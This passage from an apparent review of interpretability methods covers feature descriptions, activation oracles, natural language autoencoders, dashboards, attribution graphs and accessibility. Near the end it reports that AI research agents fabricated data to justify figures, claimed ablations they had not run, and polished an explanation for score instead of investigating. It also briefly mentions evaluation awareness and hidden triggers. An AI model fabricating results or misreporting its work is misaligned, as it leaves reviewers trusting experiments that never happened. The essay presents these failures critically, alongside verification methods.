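- Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation among all pairs. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, and it was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other.

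As a further check, they kept one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent.

Neither a plot nor a table of the embeddings could have distinguished the two algorithms, because both show what goes into the computation, not what the network does with it. A visible circle also does not always matter much to the output. The pizza network had three other circles that played little part in its predictions and, on their own, gave the right answer only 16.7 percent of the time.

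Whether these count as two algorithms also depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network follow the same, more abstract procedure. Predicting which sums a network will perform worst on requires the more detailed account, since only the pizza network performs worse when the two numbers being added differ by particular amounts.

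### Tests that miss the pattern

Numerical tests can also miss structure. Earlier researchers who applied the Fourier transform to networks trained on multiplication modulo $p$ found many strong frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of transform. The ordinary transform takes the numbers in counting order, which suits addition, but for multiplication it is more useful to order them as successive powers of a suitable number.

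With $p = 7$, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, adding the exponents gives their product as $3^5$, or 5, which matches 12 modulo 7. When the transform uses this order, the embeddings have only a few strong frequencies, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition. The ordinary Fourier transform had obscured this simple pattern, much as Anscombe's statistics hide a curve. A scatterplot might not have helped, since the labels around even a clear ring would have run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which looks random to anyone who isn't thinking of powers.

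*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work to permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. Looking for circles would not be enough here, because each permutation corresponds to a matrix rather than an angle.

A program can also search for rings directly, using persistent homology, the method Athreya and Rosen use to follow clusters of activations. They left loops out because they wanted to know how well a network separates its classes, which doesn't depend on whether a class forms a ring. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) studies the embeddings and hidden states of networks trained on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, where researchers already expect to find circles. This kind of search could find a ring that nobody had suspected, but only if someone had programmed it to count loops.

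### Days of the week and lengths of lines

Large language models contain circles too. Adding days to a weekday is addition modulo 7. If Sunday is 0, five days after Wednesday is Monday, because $3 + 5 \equiv 1 \pmod 7$. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for such structure in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, used a program to group features with similar directions, and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. A researcher can then look at a projection plot of each group, or have the program score how hard the group is to break down into simpler features.

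Some groups contained the days of the week or the months of the year, arranged in a circle in calendar order. Finding them depended largely on the automated search, since nobody could have guessed which few directions to plot among so many. The search wasn't limited to circles, so it could have found other shapes too. But its score doesn't identify the shape or its meaning, so someone still had to recognise the calendar, either from a labelled plot or from a list of the labels in order of angle.

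Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models used the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and changed the part of the activations that lay on the circle. The answers changed as they would if the models were using the circle to add.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, describes a more complicated shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model text with line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. They began with features from an automated method similar to a sparse autoencoder, and found some that each activated for a certain range of character counts. When they also averaged the activations for each count, the averages lay along a curve that bent back and forth through about six dimensions.

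The curve is a compromise between two ways of representing the counts. If the averages lay on a straight line of limited length, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and giving every count its own dimension would use too many dimensions. The features already described the same information as a list of overlapping ranges. The curve combined these ranges into a single description, which the researchers tested by changing activations and observing the predicted line breaks.

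In this case, an automated method provided the starting point, and geometry helped the researchers interpret what it had found. A plot makes the bends easy to see, although it can show only three of the six dimensions at once. The bends also show up in the similarity between two counts, which falls as the counts get further apart and then partly recovers. A researcher who thought of computing those similarities could have found the curve's shape without a plot.

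### What the pictures contributed at each stage

Gooding (2010), in *Visualizing Scientific Inference*, argues from historical cases that scientists change their images as they move from discovery to evaluation and then to communication. Nanda makes a similar distinction for interpretability in the AXRP interview. Exploratory methods, such as plotting a lot of data and looking for patterns, help a confused researcher form a hypothesis, which confirmatory methods then test.

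Pictures helped discovery most in the work on small networks. Periodic activations led Nanda to Fourier analysis, and Zhong and colleagues based their two measurements on patterns they had seen in plots. This supports Munzner's argument, but no one studied the same arrays without plots, so it is uncertain whether these researchers would have missed the patterns without them. In the work on language models, automated searches reduced the number of places to look, and researchers then had to recognise what the searches had found.

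Pictures were much less important for justifying the findings. Nanda and colleagues plot several of the periodic patterns, but they treat the patterns as suggestive evidence and rely on ablations to check that their account is correct. The ablations, Zhong and colleagues' measurements and Gross and colleagues' proofs all give results that a program can compute. Once researchers agree on such a test, they can apply it to networks that nobody has looked at. Zhong and colleagues used their measurements to classify many networks automatically as they varied the design.

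The circle has been very useful for communication. Nanda and colleagues open their paper with a diagram of it, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adapts the figure for philosophers. But in the podcast Nanda explained the algorithm aloud, telling listeners to think of each number as a rotation and of addition as one rotation after another. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, tried to describe how circles with different frequencies work together, he wondered how clear his description would be without a picture, and Nanda recommended the diagram. Gooding observes that simpler images are easier to communicate but carry less information. The diagram shows the computation for a single frequency, but the network needs several to separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours.

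## Whether written descriptions and AI readers can replace the pictures

After a program had picked out the right features in Mistral 7B, someone still had to recognise the days of the week in them. Language models can now do some of this work. They can read the passages that activate a feature and describe them in a sentence, or take in an activation directly and describe it. People could then read descriptions of a network instead of looking at pictures of it, provided the descriptions are accurate and include what readers need.

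### Descriptions written by a model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to describe the units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 reads some passages together with a unit's activation at each token, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". It then predicts the unit's activation at each token of other passages, using only the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

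Suppose a description says that a unit responds to years, and the passage is "She left in 2001." GPT-4 might guess activations of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0 for the five tokens, counting the full stop. If the real activations are 0, 0, 2, 8 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. It would be the same if the real activations were half as large, so the score depends on where the unit is active and in what proportions.

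A program can do this for every unit without anyone looking at a dashboard. However, only about 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 units, or 0.6 percent, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

Researchers have since moved from describing units to describing features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model to write descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders. Scoring can also be simpler. In Heap and colleagues' study, a model judged only which words activated the feature, rather than guessing exact activations. Scores of this general kind can now be high, but Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

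### A stricter test of the descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, re-examined 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the unit and checked whether it fit. On average, a unit was active for 64 percent of the phrases that fit its description, and only 50 percent of what activated it fit. One unit described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

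The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to "2000", with the description "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a share $p$ of all passages contains it, the chance of that is

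$$1 - (1 - p)^5$$

With one passage in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Among the 300 descriptions, the original score had almost no correlation with the stricter one ($-0.1$). This counts less against the original score than it might seem to, because all 300 descriptions scored high on it, leaving little variation to correlate.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the units had the effects their descriptions implied. For example, a language model can complete "The year after 2000 is" with the right year. If a unit represents the year, copying its activation from a run on a prompt with a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the units had this kind of effect. Inaccurate descriptions may not fully explain this result, because a model can spread a concept over many units, in which case changing one would do little even if its description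 were accurate.

These tests show that a program can check a description without anyone looking at the examples, but it still needs the activations. Huang and colleagues still inspected the generated sentences by hand, found over 95 percent of them valid, and removed the ambiguous ones. It's unclear, for instance, whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000. They remark that descriptions "often need their own explanations". A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with a description. To find out that a unit doesn't respond to Thursdays, a person or program has to go back to the examples. For a language model, those examples are passages of text, so this doesn't require a picture.

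### Asking questions about an activation

A description of a feature summarises its behaviour over many passages, while an activation oracle answers questions about the activations from one passage. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer any question about another model's activations in ordinary language. It builds on LatentQA, earlier work that was mostly limited to narrow tasks. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Researchers insert the activation into the oracle's input in place of a token and follow it with a question such as "What language is this text in?"

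According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens before or after the activation. The token prediction task suggests that an oracle might work out roughly what the surrounding text was and answer from that, as any reader could. A correct answer would then show that the activation preserves information about the text, but not that the model under study had drawn the same conclusion.

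The question can also influence the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", meaning in a test or in real use. The researchers present the two options in both orders and average the results, in case the oracle favours the option it read last. They also use activations from three depths in the model. Other researchers found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. An oracle may also fail to mention information that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of blind spots for particular concepts, distinguishes this information from what the oracle can turn into the intended answer.

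A researcher has to know what to ask an oracle, just as she has to know what to compute when she writes a program to rank attention heads. So an oracle can replace a picture when she already has a question, but it is less suited to helping her find one.

### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. They trained two language models together. One turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair is rewarded for accurate rebuilding, but everything has to pass through text. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, the measure of success is

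$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, using fewer than 500 tokens of text per activation.

This seems to show that words can carry most of what is in an activation. To check that the text was not a secret code, the researchers shuffled its paragraphs, paraphrased it and translated it into French, and the score fell only slightly. But much of the text was false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that when the autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made claims about the input, 64 percent of those about a theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of those that named something specific and 24 percent of those that gave a detail.

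The same post describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally begins with another model's guesses about what the activations represent. When the researchers replaced these with deliberately false guesses, the finished autoencoder still scored 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6 percent of the normal one's claims were plausible. The autoencoder trained on false guesses probably scored well because its text usually quoted the last token correctly and had a vaguely similar theme. An autoencoder whose training began with only the paragraph about the last token scored 0.67. The experiment used one small model and a small training set, but it shows that a high score doesn't mean the text is true.

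Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the descriptions for their themes, and to trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens. They tested this advice only on claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model is "thinking" can't be checked that way, so the researchers checked some of them indirectly. For example, when they rewrote test questions to seem more realistic, mentions of being tested fell in some cases and did not rise in others, as one would expect if the mentions reflected something in the model.

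The researchers could also check a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. This intervention tests the description without a picture or a list of top examples, though a success rate of one half leaves a good deal unexplained.

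The best evidence that text can replace pictures in exploratory work comes from a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model began its answer, and before anything in the question plausibly suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. They had noticed the references to Russian while reading prose, without looking for them, much as Nanda and Lieberum had noticed periodic activations. To see how widespread the pattern was, they used a program to count the references to each language in five conversations and graphed the counts.

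Each activation's description can be up to 500 tokens long, so describing a 10,000-token conversation could take 5 million tokens, more than most people would want to read. Each description also covers only one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that such descriptions can't yet show how representations are arranged in space, how they combine across layers, or what algorithm a model follows. For example, seven descriptions could each accurately name a day of the week without showing that the seven activations lie on a circle. A sentence can state this, but someone has to compare the activations first.

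### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, measures how much of a model's activity it can put into words at all. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they take the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to that layer's activations $h_\ell$, and average them over a thousand texts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for every word is then

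$$W_U\, J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. The words with the highest scores serve as a short description. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the list before the model had named one. Replacing the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed its answer to "Rugby".

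Only a small part of the model's activity can be expressed this way. Combinations of these word directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain, and 6 or 7 percent for a typical concept. But this small part largely determined what the model could report. When the researchers swapped only this part of one concept for another's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

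The model uses some of the remainder without putting it into words. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared among the top words. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. Someone relying on the word lists would therefore have missed the count that the model was using to break lines. Gurnee's earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found such a count as a curve in the activations.

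This result applies to reading a model's activations with its own vocabulary, and doesn't show that words in general can express only a tenth of an activation. The lens is limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated entries, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are connected. A full sentence can, and the researchers describe the line-breaking experiment well in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about a similar limit in their method, since a model may be unable to put into words a hidden trigger that other techniques can detect.

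Gurnee and colleagues still use a display to read the lens, even though it produces words. Their interactive grid shows the top word for each token and layer, and a heat map below it tracks how chosen words rise and fall. The grid is a visual representation by Perini's definition because each word's position shows where in the text and how deep in the model it occurred.

### Giving a chart to a machine

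If AI systems are going to read networks for people, it matters whether they do better with pictures or with numbers. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested two models that accept both, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated small datasets of points and asked the models to describe any patterns, without saying what to look for.

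| Task | Points in the dataset | What the wrong chart showed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the clusters | 120 points in two to five groups | A single group |
| Recognise a parabola | 20 points, of which three to nine lie past the turning point | A straight line |
| Find the outlier | Points near a line, with one moved up or down | The points before the move |

Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 100 datasets at each level. Each of the two models was given every dataset in five conditions: the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, the numbers with a wrong chart, the numbers with a correct scatterplot, and the correct scatterplot alone. This made 12,000 trials in total. The blank image was included to check whether any improvement came from the chart's content or just from the presence of an image.

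A correct scatterplot helped on all three tasks, and generally helped more as the patterns became harder to detect. When the data had four or five clusters, the plot made GPT-4.1 at least 2.3 times as accurate and Claude 3.5 at least 1.7 times as accurate. The blank image didn't help. Without a plot, the models tended to compute averages, ranges and other summary statistics. An analyst who relied on such statistics would miss the differences between Anscombe's four datasets.

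Adding the numbers to a scatterplot sometimes made Claude do worse. When a parabola had only five points past its turning point, Claude did 3.7 times better with the scatterplot alone than with both. With outliers, it usually did at least as well with both as with the plot alone, perhaps because the task involves picking out a particular value.

The models were also easy to mislead. When the chart in the cluster task was wrong, they mentioned that it didn't match the numbers in only 7 of 800 trials. They tended to report two clusters, whatever the true number. With a wrong chart of a parabola, their success rate was less than half that in any other condition. Even correct charts could mislead them. When the data had just three points past the turning point, Claude called the curve logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid in 91 percent of its answers when it saw the plot, and in 25 percent when it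 had only the numbers.

Li and colleagues review earlier studies that found other weaknesses in how such models read charts. The models could recognise titles, axes and broad trends, but did poorly with deceptive designs, low-contrast colours and stacked charts. One study repeated a classic experiment in which people judge proportions in charts, and found that models performed similarly to people on some tasks and designs.

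Li and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept. All the data were synthetic, the only charts were simple scatterplots, and both models are now old. The experiment also didn't test systems with advanced tool use. A current system that can run code might count the clusters in a set of 120 points with a standard program, without needing the plot or a careful reading of the numbers. Li and colleagues leave open whether such systems would still benefit from a chart.

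### Why a plot might help a reader without eyes

The scatterplot contained only information that was already in the numbers, and it was less precise. It must therefore have helped by making the information easier to use, a difference Larkin and Simon called computational. To find clusters in a list of 120 points, a reader may have to compare many of the 7,140 possible pairs, whereas a plot already places nearby points next to each other. This advantage doesn't depend on eyes, so a machine that processes an image region by region might benefit too.

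The experiment can't establish that, however, because these models learned from images and charts that people had made for one another, often with explanatory text. A model might do well with scatterplots because of practice, just as a physicist in 1926 did with wave equations. The similarities between models and people on some chart-reading tasks fit this explanation, but they would also fit the view that some layouts are easier for any reader.

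Li and colleagues also shuffled the points before listing them, which made the numbers harder to use. If they had sorted the parabola's points from left to right, the second coordinate would have changed direction partway down the list, and a model might have detected the turn without a plot. Larkin and Simon's diagrammatic version owed its advantage to this kind of indexing. A better-ordered list might therefore have closed part of the gap with the picture. A fairer test would include sorted lists and grids of counts, and would give a model as much training on these as it has had on charts.

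An AI system can also receive activations directly, as the model under study does, instead of reading them as printed digits. Activation oracles work this way. Li and colleagues' results don't show whether a scatterplot would help such a system.

An AI system could also look at a plot and describe it to a person in words. She would not need to see the picture, but her understanding would still depend on it and on how well the system had read it. If GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 had been given a chart of a network's activations that did not match the numbers, it would probably have described the wrong pattern without warning her of the mismatch.

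## What follows for interpretability tools

People who build interpretability tools have to decide what to draw, what to print as text or numbers, and what to leave to a program. A feature dashboard combines all three. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dashboards for open language models, has one for feature 20156 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The feature is one of 131,072 that a sparse autoencoder found in the activations of layer 9, and it appears to respond to the word "dashboard".

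### A dashboard, item by item

Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features* describes what a dashboard usually contains. Only one of the five items below uses spatial layout for more than ordering words or ranking a list.

| Item | Is the content spatial? | Substitute without a picture | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts | Only word order | None needed | Nothing |
| Colouring by activation | No | A number after each token | The strongest tokens no longer stand out |
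| Histogram of activations | Yes, position and height stand for size and frequency | A count for each range | The overall shape at a glance |
| Promoted and suppressed words | Only the ranking | The same lists with their scores | Almost nothing |
| Written label | No | None needed | Nothing |

Without the colouring, a reader can badly misinterpret a feature. Stanford NLP lists top examples for a feature labelled "phrases related to introductions and presenting people or concepts". In plain text, one example includes "Allow me to introduce a fascinating practice" and another "a fascinating dialogue". A reader who can't tell which word activated the feature can't rule out that it responds to "fascinating". Printing the activation after each token solves this problem, but makes the passage much harder to read. For example, a dashboard from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives 0.831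 for the token "this", 0.562 for a colon and 1.30 for "Top".

The histogram matters because the top examples show little of what a feature does. In a 2025 research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied features of a smaller Gemma model and found that the strongest activations often looked clean, while the weaker ones, more than 98 percent of the total, were much noisier. A histogram shows how many weak activations there are but not what triggers them, so a dashboard also needs example texts from the lower ranges.

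For a rare feature, a list can replace the histogram. Neuronpedia built the page for feature 20156 from 24,576 texts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, and gives the feature's density as 0.003 percent. If density is the share of tokens that activate the feature, about 94 tokens do, and a person could read them all in order of activation strength.

The promoted words are those whose scores as the next token rise most when the feature is active. For feature 20156, all ten are forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with values from 2.17 to 1.12. The suppressed words, which include "wine", "Bitter" and "bite", have small values, all between −0.28 and −0.36, so any theme they seem to share is probably noise. Readers who saw the list without the values might take that theme seriously.

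The page has two labels for the feature, written by different language models. One is "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and the other is just "dashboard". Only the second implies that the feature should respond to the dashboard of a car. The promoted words don't show whether it does, but a user can find out by typing a sentence about a car's dashboard into the page's test box and reading the activations.

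Other pages show why readers need more than a label. Neuronpedia labels one feature "documentation links and related topics", yet "documentation" is among the words the feature suppresses. It promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", so perhaps it helps the model predict the headings of a manual. Neuronpedia labels another feature "managed dashboard projects", but the words it promotes include "Resolved" and "tidy", and none has a value above 0.41. Either the label is wrong or the word list is uninformative, and a reader who saw only one would not know there was a problem.

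### Following a path through a graph

A dashboard describes a single feature across many texts, whereas an attribution graph shows how features contributed to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version many researchers now use. Its method replaces part of the model's computation with features from a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, then traces how these features affect each other on a single prompt.

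Each node in the graph is an active feature, a token of the prompt, a possible output, or an error, meaning a part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose two features with activations of 3 and 2 connect to a third with strengths of 0.5 and −0.4. The edges are then 1.5 and −0.8, and the third feature receives 0.7, which activates it if its threshold is lower than that.

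In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for saying its word's first letter, then to features for saying "DAG", and finally to the output. Ameisen and colleagues draw the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top, but the essential content is which nodes connect and how strongly. A list of edges would preserve that information and let a program easily find the strongest path, but a person would find it hard to follow a path through the list.

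A drawing of the whole graph would hardly be easier to use, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 percent. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they built an interactive interface where a researcher follows a few paths at a time and keeps track of the nodes she has visited. The tidy diagram in the article is a summary she might draw afterwards, grouping similar features in boxes.

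The graph's omissions can also mislead readers. The method holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show. They check their graphs by changing a feature's activation in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The results generally agree in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

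### What each view asks of a tool

If researchers need pictures, developers should focus on interfaces for exploring. A user should be able to move quickly from one feature to similar ones, try a new text, or look at random examples without a hypothesis. Few people have studied what researchers need, so it is hard to say which designs help most. In *Visualizing Interpretability*, Davis (2025) designed a prototype with three kinds of diagram after an interview with one researcher and a survey that drew two responses. He had not yet tested whether people could use it.

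If pictures are only convenient, a tool should let people state and test every claim without the figure. The label "previous-token head" shows why this matters. Earlier researchers gave this label to an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, while studying how the model completes sentences about two people. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The head may still fit the label in the original task, but a tool that stored the label as a rule, with the texts used to test it and how often it held, would have made the label's limits obvious.

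If pictures mislead, each one should come with several alternatives, a baseline and a test of faithfulness. On a dashboard, the alternatives would be examples from different ranges of activation and from more than one dataset. The baseline could be a feature from a network with random weights, since Heap and colleagues found that such features can also have clear examples and accurate descriptions. The test could show how switching the feature off affects the model's output. For an attribution graph, the tool could list both failed and successful predictions, and show how much of each feature's input comes from error nodes.

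All three views support linking a picture to the data behind it. Someone who notices a pattern can then test it, a sceptic can look for what the picture hides, and a person who can't see the picture can choose another format. The programming library *circuit-tracer* comes close to providing this link for attribution graphs. It computes the graph, displays it in a browser, and lets the user change feature values and observe the output. Anthropic released it in May 2025, along with an interface on Neuronpedia (Anthropic, 2025).

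The three sets of advice compete for developers' time, computing power and screen space. An exploratory interface has to be fast and uncluttered, which is difficult when every image comes with four alternatives and a baseline. A random-network baseline requires training another autoencoder. Rules don't help someone who doesn't yet know what to claim. Thorough investigation is also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that examined features for $0.39 to $1.70 each, so examining all 131,072 features in the Gemma autoencoder at those prices would cost about $51,000 to $223,000. It would be more sensible to keep the pictures quick to produce while people are exploring, and to run baselines and interventions only for the few features on which a conclusion depends.

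### Access for blind and low-vision users

There is little research on how blind people use explanations of AI systems, and the studies described here did not test feature dashboards or attribution graphs. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Three discussed accessibility, mostly for colour-blind people, and only one included participants who reported impaired vision.

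Peixoto and colleagues then built a prototype for a traffic manager who uses a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. It predicted traffic with a random forest, a collection of decision trees rather than a neural network. For each prediction, two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimated how much each input had contributed. After consulting six accessibility experts, the team added a text description to every chart. They also added keyboard navigation to the most detailed chart, with a sound for each data point.

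Ten people with sight loss signed up to try the prototype, but only three took part fully. All three said the simplified explanations gave them a better overall understanding than the detailed ones. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and found tables hard to follow even when the screen reader read out the row headings. Three people provide only weak evidence, but their responses suggest that turning a heat map into a table may not make it accessible.

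One participant struggled with the detailed SHAP chart despite its description, possibly because the description explained how to read the chart but gave none of its values. The description of the detailed LIME chart, by contrast, gave a contribution of 1,778.71 for road occupancy and 1,336.19 for speed. Text alternatives for interpretability figures can have the same fault as the SHAP description. In March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote about Anthropic's attribution graphs and included a screenshot of three of them. Its description was unusually full, with the prompts and the predicted words in English, Chinese and French, but it left out the nodes and edges that connect them.

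A conversation can supply details that a fixed description leaves out. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use AI systems for tasks such as identifying objects in photographs. The participants strongly preferred a conversation to a long description of the whole scene. One liked that they could ask whether a shirt was really red and hear that it was maroon. But a system may change its answer simply because someone questioned it, and the user can't see the shirt. Participants also tended to blame their own photographs for the system's mistakes. One participant had a better check and scanned a can's barcode to see whether it agreed with the AI system's description. A spoken explanation of a network would similarly need a test that doesn't depend on the system giving the explanation.

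Other work is at the proposal stage. *From Plots to Words* (2026) describes a forecasting system that writes explanations from the model's numbers, including its uncertainty, rather than from an image of a chart. The paper says that blind people neither helped design the system nor tested it. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) recommends language because people can receive it as print, speech or braille. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) calls for explanations that use sound and several senses at once.

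The histogram on a dashboard would suit the sonification that Coppin and colleagues propose, in which a listener moves along a chart with the arrow keys and hears its height as pitch and its left-to-right position in stereo. They think touch might convey shapes better than sound does, but point out that braille displays are expensive and that touch screens convey information poorly by feel. For now, the easiest improvement to a dashboard would be to let a screen reader announce the activation after each strongly active word, since the tool already has the number.

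### Tools for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly given interpretability work to AI agents, language models that can run tools and decide what to try next. An agent can use a dashboard's data without viewing the page. Neuronpedia provides each feature's data as JSON, a text format that programs can read, and lets programs use all its functions.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding features in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the model that contains feature 20156. Given a concept such as Portuguese text, an agent had to find the feature that best matched it among 131,072. The agent could write up to 64 test passages at a time, and a tool returned either the features most active on them or measurements of features the agent had chosen. A good agent would compare passages in Portuguese with English passages about Portuguese, to rule out features that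 respond to the topic rather than the language.

The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that separated the concept from such alternatives, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The agents did much worse at finding features that, when strengthened, made the model write about the concept, with a top score of 31.5 against the experts' 57.8. They often misread their own measurements, so giving a reader numbers instead of pictures doesn't prevent misinterpretation. No agent received plots, so the experiment doesn't show whether plots would have helped.

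More tools haven't reliably led to better explanations either. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent functions that return attention weights, the words suggested by an intermediate activation, and the effect of replacing an activation. The agent used them about 14 times for each part of a model but did no better overall than a language model given one fixed batch of results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped such agents. Developers are still adding tools, and *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system whose agents can choose from 32 interpretability methods.

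Agents still work with pictures in some of these systems. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, recommends giving agents a notebook, a file that keeps code, results and figures together. Goodfire's researchers found that agents need to be able to interpret images because so many experiments produce them. They also found that agents could be dishonest or careless with results. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might invent data and justify a figure, which could look entirely convincing, by saying it showed the trend the agent would have expected.

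Text reports can be just as unreliable. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. He concedes that researchers don't yet have the tools to assess evaluator agents.

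An explanation can also score well even when the work behind it is poor. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories about one feature, then made 45 attempts to reword its explanation for a gain of 2 percent instead of investigating further. People who saw only the final label and its score would have missed this. They also need the exact claim, the code and data behind it, the failed tests, and example texts picked at random by a program rather than chosen by the agent.

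Goodfire considers human checking the main bottleneck in this kind of research. A second agent can look for obvious errors first, as one does at Goodfire, but people still have to decide which results to trust. A histogram or heat map can speed up that work because it may show in seconds that a label fits only the strongest activations. The reviewer should be able to draw the plot herself from the stored activations, because a figure supplied by the agent also needs checking.
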